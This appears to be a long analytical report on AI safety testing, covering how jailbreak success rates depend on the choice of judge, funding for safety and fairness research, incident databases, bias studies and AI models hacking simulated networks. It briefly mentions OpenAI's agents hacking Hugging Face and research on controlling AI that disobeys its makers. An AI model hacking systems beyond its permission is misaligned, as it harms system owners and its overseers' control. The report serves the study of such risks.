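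The lowest and highest rates, 1.9 and 7.7 per cent, are for the same 520 answers from Llama-3. Llama-2 was the more vulnerable model according to the HarmBench classifier, but Llama-3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference found with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels showed little difference between the models. The reversal shows how a paper could reach the wrong conclusion, but it isn't evidence that evaluators' results usually conflict about which model is safer, since the two models' rates were within a percentage point of each other under six of the eight evaluators.

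All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly always judging that the attack had failed. But they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human had labelled as successes. Agreement was high mainly because most replies were easy to judge.

The same scores can give different success rates, depending on the threshold for success. One of the GPT-4o judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent.

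The second attack method worked far better than the first under every evaluator, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of evaluator therefore matters most when the gap is small or the harms are of different kinds.

### How a missing category hides a harm

OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 successes, including 23 replies to requests for misinformation. It also examined only the reply, and flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human had not counted. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, mostly in response to requests about bombs or other weapons. A developer relying on this classifier would have overestimated the model's weapons problem and largely missed the misinformation.

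Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language but left it out of the comparison. It caught none of the 48 successes, because a reply can explain how to commit a crime without using toxic language.

Safety testing can miss a harm at several points. If the instructions don't mention the harm, testers may never try to produce it. If the dataset has no question about it, an automated test won't cover it. If the scoring program has no label for it, a successful attack is recorded as a failure. The final report may then show zero cases of the harm, just as it would for a well-behaved model.

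The standard for the human labels depended on how serious the request was. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, an attack counted as successful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't fully work. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, so that attack counted as a failure. For fake news or insults, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. This rule is sensible for a safety team, but it makes attacks involving weapons easier to count than attacks involving fake news, so the two rates aren't comparable. Only one person applied the rule, and someone else might have labelled some answers differently.

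### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately.

Their example of the first problem is a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98), so the gap doesn't show which method is better. The same mistake can occur in exercises that compare harms, for instance if security testers may retry many times but bias testers get one question each.

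The second condition fails when the test questions don't fit their category. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that some were innocent, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The study that used the set had reported that political activity had the highest success rate of any category on two OpenAI models, at over 80 per cent. But answering only one of the ten political requests would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The political category may have had the highest success rate largely because its questions were mild.

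Errors by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a judge reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76 per cent of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, compared with 90 and 30 per cent for the second system. The judge's errors therefore lower the first system's reported rate and raise the second's.

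The same formula applies when comparing two harms. In a hypothetical test, 5 per cent of attempts to draw out bias succeed, and 1 per cent of attempts to get help with weapons do. The judge has no category for bias, so it misses every bias success, but it catches 90 per cent of the weapons successes. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of all failed attempts. The reported rates will be about 0.95 per cent for bias and 1.9 per cent for weapons. Help with weapons will appear about twice as common as bias, although bias is actually five times as common. Running more attempts would reduce chance variation but would not correct the judge's errors.

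Chouldechova and colleagues object to ranking problems by the number of examples found, but not to red teaming that looks for faults without counting them.

### What an experiment on priorities would need

The paper compares success rates to results from a medical trial, where it would be unfair to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. An experiment on testing priorities could also borrow random assignment from such trials. Organisers would recruit one pool of testers, randomly assign each to look for discriminatory bias or security threats, and give everyone the same model, hours and pay. Without random assignment, a difference between the two groups' results might only reflect who volunteered to look for which harm.

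Purely random assignment would sometimes give a linguist the task of breaking into a network. Organisers could instead randomise within each profession, so that half of the linguists and half of the security engineers look for each harm. This would show how productive each profession is at finding each kind of harm, which would help someone decide whom to hire.

Experiments should also use several versions of the instructions for each harm, with similar lengths and similar use of examples and definitions. With only one version per harm, researchers could not separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the wording. The simulation's results on examples have this weakness.

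The number of testers matters more than the number of attempts, since a few very active people can produce most of the attacks. Suppose the standard deviation of testers' severity-weighted totals equals their mean. Detecting that the average total for one harm is 50% higher than for another would then take about 63 testers per harm, by the same standards as the earlier hiring audit example. A large convention could recruit that many, but most expert panels could not.

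Finally, graders would have to score every finding on the same severity scale, based on how badly it could hurt someone, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage. They should first check a sample by hand to see whether the automated judge misses one kind of harm more often than the other. A suspected pattern of bias would need an audit before it got a score.

The fairness, security and catastrophic-risk communities will probably weight that scale differently, so organisers should have each group set its own weights and publish the results under all of them. If the same harm ranks first under every set of weights, developers can be fairly confident that further testing there will find more serious faults. If the ranking changes with the weights, running more attacks won't resolve the groups' disagreement.

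## Who funds the work and who collaborates with whom

Comparing bias and security testing properly would require paying about 126 testers. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have a lot of money to give, and governments pay for their own security testers. Foundations that care about fairness have also pledged large sums, but testing models isn't among their stated priorities.

### What the funders have promised

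Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known donor to catastrophic-risk research. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* counts "commitments", meaning approved grants that it may pay out over several years. Coefficient has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a lab which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not do what their makers want. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, has also been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute.

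In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged money for the AI priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris had just set out, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) lists the subjects as equity, democracy and human rights. Another coalition of ten, Humanity AI, followed in October 2025. Its five areas are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

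The AI Security Institute publishes its yearly budget. HM Treasury announces more money for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but doesn't say how many years the money covers. Britain also pays for outside research. Greenberg, in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*, describes an alignment fund that Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's AI institute have joined, and Sims describes a security laboratory that invites companies to add to the government's initial funding. In the United States, Congress allowed the federal centre "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give its current budget as $11 million.

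| Funder or programme | Sum | Pledged or spent, and over what period | Community it favours | Part tied to testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and recruitment to the field | $168m in 2024, $351m in 2025, over $1bn expected in 2026 | Committed; some grants last two or three years | Catastrophic risk | No separate figure |
| Ten foundations, 2023 | Over $200m | Pledged; no period announced | Fairness | No separate figure |
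| Humanity AI, 2025 | $500m | Pledged over five years | Fairness, among much else | Not a stated priority |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | Budget for each year | Security and catastrophic risk | No separate figure, but testing is a core task |
| Extra for the UK institute, October 2026 | £120m | Promised; no period given | Security and catastrophic risk | Shared with research and standards |
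| US centre, fiscal 2026 | $10m to $11m | Budget for one year | Security | No separate figure, but testing is a core task |
| US centre, fiscal 2027 | $28m | Requested for one year | Security | As above |
| UK Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5m | Offered as grants | Security and catastrophic risk | No separate figure |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £15m | Pledged by governments and companies | Catastrophic risk | No separate figure |
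| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research, 2024 | £8.22m | First round of public money | Security | No separate figure |
| UK Fairness Innovation Challenge | £465,000 | Awarded as grants | Fairness | No separate figure |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to £200m in free use of their models | Promised; no period given | Security | None; it supports a laboratory for detecting biological threats |

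Coefficient expects to commit at least twice as much in 2026 as Humanity AI has pledged for five years. The gap in yearly spending is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a three-year grant counts in full in the year it is approved. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that some of Coefficient's grants are not public, so outsiders can't add them up.

Adding the two foundation pledges together may count some grants twice, because Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network joined both. Pledges also take time to become grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced one early batch, worth 2 per cent of the Humanity AI total.

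Some of the community labels are doubtful. Humanity AI's "security" area ranges from driverless cars to automated credit decisions, so a bias audit of a lending model could qualify as security work. The UK institute studies hacking, but also alignment and how AI might influence people's views. Coefficient's totals include security, and its separate biosecurity programme has committed more than $150 million so far in 2026.

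### How much of the money pays for testing

Open Philanthropy recommended $130,000 for ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, to fund a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether AI agents can devise attacks that beat published defences. Few grants are as easy to classify. Coefficient's grant to Redwood is harder. The lab's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which is useful to testers but isn't a test, and the grant also pays for the rest of the lab's research.

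Testing can cost little compared with these totals. Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowd workers cost roughly $600,000 or more, so 1% of Humanity AI's pledge would pay for about eight exercises of that size. If fairness testing is short of money, it is largely because these donors chose to support other things.

A shortage of people may limit the work more than a shortage of money. A Coefficient staff member writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and vet projects. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so its author has a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient also says staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and a bigger budget won't produce many more tests if nobody is available to run them.

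Redwood's private grant is worth at least $35 million a year, more than three times the US centre's budget. ABC News reports that the centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House asked Congress to raise the centre's budget by $17 million for fiscal 2027 and cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14 per cent. Gates and Szakal tie the increase to cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models, but do not mention discrimination.

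In Britain, one year of the institute's budget is about 140 times the grants from the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That comparison understates the funding available for fairness work. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030, according to Greenberg, and some of it may well go to research on bias.

The table also leaves out what companies spend on their own security testing, including the salaries of Microsoft's red team, the bounties developers pay to hackers, and the fees of contractors who test models before release. Even a published security budget would be a poor measure of this spending, because most companies also protect their offices, passwords and customer records. Total spending on security testing is therefore larger than the table suggests, by an unknown amount. So is spending on bias testing, since in-house red teams often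 test for both.

### Whether donors steered policy towards catastrophe

In October 2023, Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Politico, the network was pushing catastrophic AI risks to the top of the policy agenda, which could draw attention away from other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

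The Horizon Institute, which places the fellows, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was separate and dismissed concerns that the donor had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a partisan article based on one from Politico. Even if Levine is right, the money could still have mattered, because a donor can influence policy by paying for people who already share its worries.

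Open Philanthropy had argued for such grants in public, so Lazzaro's (2023) description of this influence in Fortune as covert seems too strong. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, praised the Nunn-Lugar programme, which had helped dismantle more than 7,600 Soviet nuclear warheads, as an example of how governing a technology can reduce catastrophic risk.

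DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarises a later Politico article, makes the more serious claim that RAND played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10.5 million for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. Matheny put the money into a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. RAND told Politico that it exists to do research and share it. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

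The order supports about half of Politico's argument. It left discrimination out of its examples of dangers from the most powerful models but included it in its definition of red teaming. So even if people with ties to the donor helped write the order, the text still covered bias.

Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, told Politico that the licences the network favoured would suit only a few large companies and entrench them further. The worry is reasonable, but the order required reports and did not create licences.

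Donors' influence is also a poor explanation for the events of 2025. Lutnick's list of risks for the US centre omitted both bias and loss of control, and a successful campaign by catastrophic-risk donors would presumably have kept loss of control on the list. Britain kept loss of control, which had been in its plans since 2023.

### Whether the money came before or after the attention

Open Philanthropy was making grants for AI policy before ChatGPT existed and before most politicians had thought about AI, so these early grants could have contributed to the later change in priorities. They are a plausible reason why officials who wanted advice in 2023 found so many people ready to talk about catastrophe.

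The ten foundations' pledge that year mostly followed attention the issues were already getting. According to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, they would align their grants with the needs Harris had identified that same day. The foundations may have influenced the administration earlier by other means, but that pledge can't have set its agenda.

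Coefficient's recent growth is also mostly a response to outside developments. Coefficient cites faster progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, and revenue growth at AI companies, and it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors. The billion dollars of 2026 came too late to explain why Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. The money may influence what happens next, because organisations that hire now will have staff to send to the next government that asks for help.

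### Whether company money narrows fairness research

The best-known evidence that a company's funding influences what its researchers publish comes from Google. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. Google fired Mitchell two months later for what it called breaches of its code of conduct and security rules.

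Accounts of the departures conflict, but the employer clearly tried to keep its name off a critique of the kind of product it was building. This is good evidence of what can happen to a company's own staff. It is weaker evidence about university researchers with company grants, because a company can't order them to withdraw a paper.

Company money also sometimes widens fairness work. Google's model reports later scored highest on bias in the study by Reuel's team, and Twitter paid outsiders to look for bias. But a company can usually stop paying when the findings become inconvenient. A commercial developer told Reuel's team that bias was something "we downplay", which suggests that companies are tempted to do so. Comparing what the same researchers studied before and after they took company money would be a much better test than any of these cases.

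Humanity AI's founders evidently share the worry. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) says they aim to reduce developers' influence over AI. The foundations are independent of today's AI companies, but not of the technology industry as a whole. eBay's founder set up the Omidyar Network, and the Packard Foundation's wealth came from Hewlett-Packard.

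Companies can also draw researchers towards other subjects by funding work on them. In the British schemes, companies support work on alignment and biosecurity, but the government had chosen both subjects, so in these cases the companies followed public policy.

### Who writes papers with whom

Funding shows what donors want, but not whether the safety and ethics communities work together. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure that in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

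The keywords also determined each paper's label:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper with a score of 1 counts as "pure safety", one with a score of 0 as "pure ethics", and anything in between as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent were pure safety, 45.9 per cent pure ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed. Authors were classified the same way, using the combined scores of their papers.

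The main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-author links are between researchers in the same camp. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Both numbers are weaker evidence of a split than they seem.

### Half of the regular authors do both

The network contains only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers. Of these, 27 per cent are classed as pure safety, 22 per cent as pure ethics and 51 per cent as mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. The size of the mixed group is hard to reconcile with two isolated camps.

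It isn't clear how they were treated in calculating the 83.1 per cent figure. Under the paper's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Yet 16.9 per cent of the links apparently cross between the camps.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay in their own camp. If there are only two groups, these figures fit the overall share of 83.1 per cent exactly, with about 77 links within ethics and 36 between the camps for every 100 within safety. The calculation therefore seems either to have put mixed authors in the nearer camp or to have used a looser definition of "pure" and left the rest out. Either way, the overall figure does not separate out the people who work on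 both subjects.

The labels also make co-authors look alike. Suppose each author writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and the author gets the majority label. Two people who share one paper will then have the same label 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, because that paper counts towards both labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this can't correct for the effect because it breaks the connection between a label and the papers behind it.

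### Why a few authors connect everyone

The claim about 5 per cent of papers seems to be a mistake, since the results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect almost any co-author network, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics.

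Roytburg and Miller find somewhat better evidence of a divide in the distance between researchers. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is lower still, at 15 per cent, so part of the apparent gap may arise because ethics research is scattered among many small groups.

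### Where security researchers went

The study has no separate category for security and treats "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "AI misuse" as safety keywords. The language model was instructed to exclude papers on ordinary cybersecurity. The 12 conferences don't include the USENIX Security Symposium. SaTML, the one that specialises in secure machine learning, supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers, while the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supplied 1,349.

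The study therefore puts an engineer who studies jailbreaks in the same camp as a philosopher who worries about human extinction, although they may have little else in common. It also covers the catastrophic-risk community thinly, because it excludes preprints and forums, where much of that community's work appears. The results can't show whether security researchers collaborate more with fairness researchers or with people who study catastrophe, and those are the groups competing for testers' time.

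Some keywords further blur the line between safety and ethics. "Deepfakes" is an ethics term even though people often make them to harm someone, and "testing" and "validation" are safety terms. A paper on gender bias that matches "validation" is therefore labelled as mixed, even if its authors have never thought about catastrophic risk. In a check on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly marked 41 per cent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 per cent as ethics. The language model removed most of these papers, but the remaining papers' labels still depended on the keywords.

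Roytburg and Miller blame the divide on separate conferences, university departments and sources of funding, though they didn't measure funding. They propose conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, and benchmarks that test whether a model can resist jailbreaks while treating groups equally. Funders could attach the same conditions to grants. Matching published grants to the authors in the network would show whether researchers who share a funder already collaborate across the divide more often than others.

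## Harm observed in use and threats measured in tests

People usually use incident records to learn which harms AI causes, because grants and joint papers show only which harms researchers want to study. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a case, and editors at the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative review it. By mid-November 2026, the database's incident numbers had passed 1,800.

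### What the incident records contain

The cases range from robotaxi crashes to fake celebrity endorsements. To make them countable, Simon Mylius built an automated system that sorts them into the seven domains of the MIT repository. The AI Incident Database publishes a provisional version covering 988 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
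| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The other two domains together | 40 | 4% |

Whether these counts favour testing security first depends on which malicious uses are treated as security threats. Malicious use ranks first with 283 incidents, but 193 of them are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and another 84 are disinformation and surveillance. Only six fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the dangers that governments cite when they put security first. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation has 115 incidents. Security incidents outnumber these by more than two to one if all malicious use is included, but are outnumbered by about nineteen to one if only the six are.

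A later count in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35 per cent of all incidents, and 57 per cent of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Fraud again accounts for most incidents in this domain, 329 of 426. Its share of all reports rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the initiative, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

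The automated sorting is probably good enough for broad domains, but severity ratings are much less reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, which is a low standard. Weighting the incident counts by severity therefore means relying on ratings that two experts would often dispute.

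### Why the counts mislead

Before an incident enters a database, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and the database must pick up the report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes which cases are likely to be recorded. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a good chance of being recorded because it is dramatic, obviously produced by AI and likely to go viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance, partly because the lender may replace the model before anyone sees the pattern.

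The database depends on press reports, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that almost all of them are in English. It also depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them (84 per cent).

Incident counts can depend on what an editor chooses to search for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Of the 25 entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier ones. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same search in local news about lending or welfare decisions might have turned up a cluster of discrimination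 cases.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gets a much higher total by collecting incidents automatically from news articles. When the AI Incident Database had 1,460 entries, the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could have led to harm. By November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards combined. It notes that they have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth in the raw numbers comes from journalists writing more about AI.

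Each entry counts once, however many people the incident affected. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which reportedly learned to prefer men from a decade of mostly male CVs, is a single entry in the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* list. So is the case of a Canadian woman who lost $14,000 to a fake video of a YouTube star. Counting this way can hide the scale of fraud as well as discrimination, since a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims is also one entry.

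Incidents can also enter the database years late. Maryland police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly after a false lead from facial recognition, and the case entered the database in 2026. A table of last year's incidents will therefore miss some that are recorded later.

The database misses attacks for different reasons. Criminals hide what they do, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that failed attacks go unreported. If a developer's safeguards stop a thousand people from getting help with malicious software, the database gains no entries. Six entries for cyberattacks and weapons could mean that the threat is small, that the defences work or that victims don't report attacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks was growing relative to the number of attempts, but concluded that the public data were insufficient.

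Even a well-documented harm can look very different once someone estimates how many people were exposed to it. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers calculated how often chatbots had responded badly:

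| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. But a regulator who saw only the database entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, even though each conversation was probably becoming safer.

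New reporting laws may not correct the imbalance. California requires leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and New York will do so from 2027. Neither law covers ordinary discrimination or requires the state to publish the reports. Official American records will therefore accumulate security incidents, however common bias is. The EU's rules on serious incidents cover breaches of fundamental rights, but they also don't require publication.

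### How large the measured bias is

Controlled measurements of bias avoid these problems, because the researcher chooses the cases and knows how many there were. One of the strongest comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning the writer's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In a mock murder sentencing, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

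No court uses a chatbot this way, so the percentages don't describe real defendants, but they show that a model can treat people differently because of how they write. An employer's software could easily do the same when it reads a cover letter.

Larger models expressed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more hidden prejudice, a pattern CDT had pointed out in its objection to the EU Code. Training on human feedback, the usual way to make chatbots polite, did not remove the hidden prejudice. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models were fairly complimentary. A red team that tests for bias by naming groups, as DeepMind's automated tester did in 2022, could therefore find no bias in such a model. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so someone would have to repeat the study to learn whether today's much larger models are worse.

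The gaps in hiring tests are smaller. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

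Applicants and most red teams can't see a gap of that size, but it adds up when employers screen many people. The study also found a bias in favour of women, so a developer who tested only for prejudice against women would have found nothing to fix. It tested bare models, whereas a finished hiring product might hide names or add a human reviewer. The database's own hiring cases can't show how much bias remains in practice, because its recent entries on Eightfold's applicant scoring and Meta's AI-assisted layoffs record allegations, and nobody has published a measurement of either.

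The best evidence from a system in actual use is an older study of health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this bias would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That effect is far larger than the one in the hiring test, and software of this type was sorting many millions of patients. The bias involved no attacker, patients could not have noticed it, and the auditors needed hospital records to find it.

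Face recognition has the most visible victims. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests after police relied on it, and Atherton lists the case of a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota. These harms are serious, but they are evidence of discriminatory bias only if the software makes such mistakes more often for some groups. A list of arrests can't establish that without data on how many searches the police ran and on whom.

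### Whether chatbots help a novice make a virus

The argument for prioritizing security threats because of their severity rests largely on engineered pathogens, and one experiment has tested part of it in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

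Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without them. The difference could easily be due to chance. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and those with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

The trial did find hints of a benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, particularly growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. It also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both a reduction in success and an increase large enough to worry biosecurity officials.

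So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

The result is still a useful check on claims based on written tests, where models had already outperformed experts. It suggests that a lack of manual skill held novices back more than missing information did. It applies much less to trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and the newest ones are far more capable. A developer deciding how much biology testing to do needs a new trial with more people, because the old one doesn't justify cutting the work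 or show that it is urgent.

### What AI can do to a simulated network

Tests of hacking have produced much clearer results. In December 2026 the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the hardest simulated company network it had built, which had stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

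Attacks were also cheap. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, which is at most a few hours' pay for a security professional.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is consistent with any true success rate above about 78 per cent, but this estimate applies only to this network. A real company might have alert staff or, like many, weaker defences than the simulation.

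The speed of improvement is harder to dismiss. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, two models were reliably beating a much harder network. The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the next models improved faster than that.

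The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

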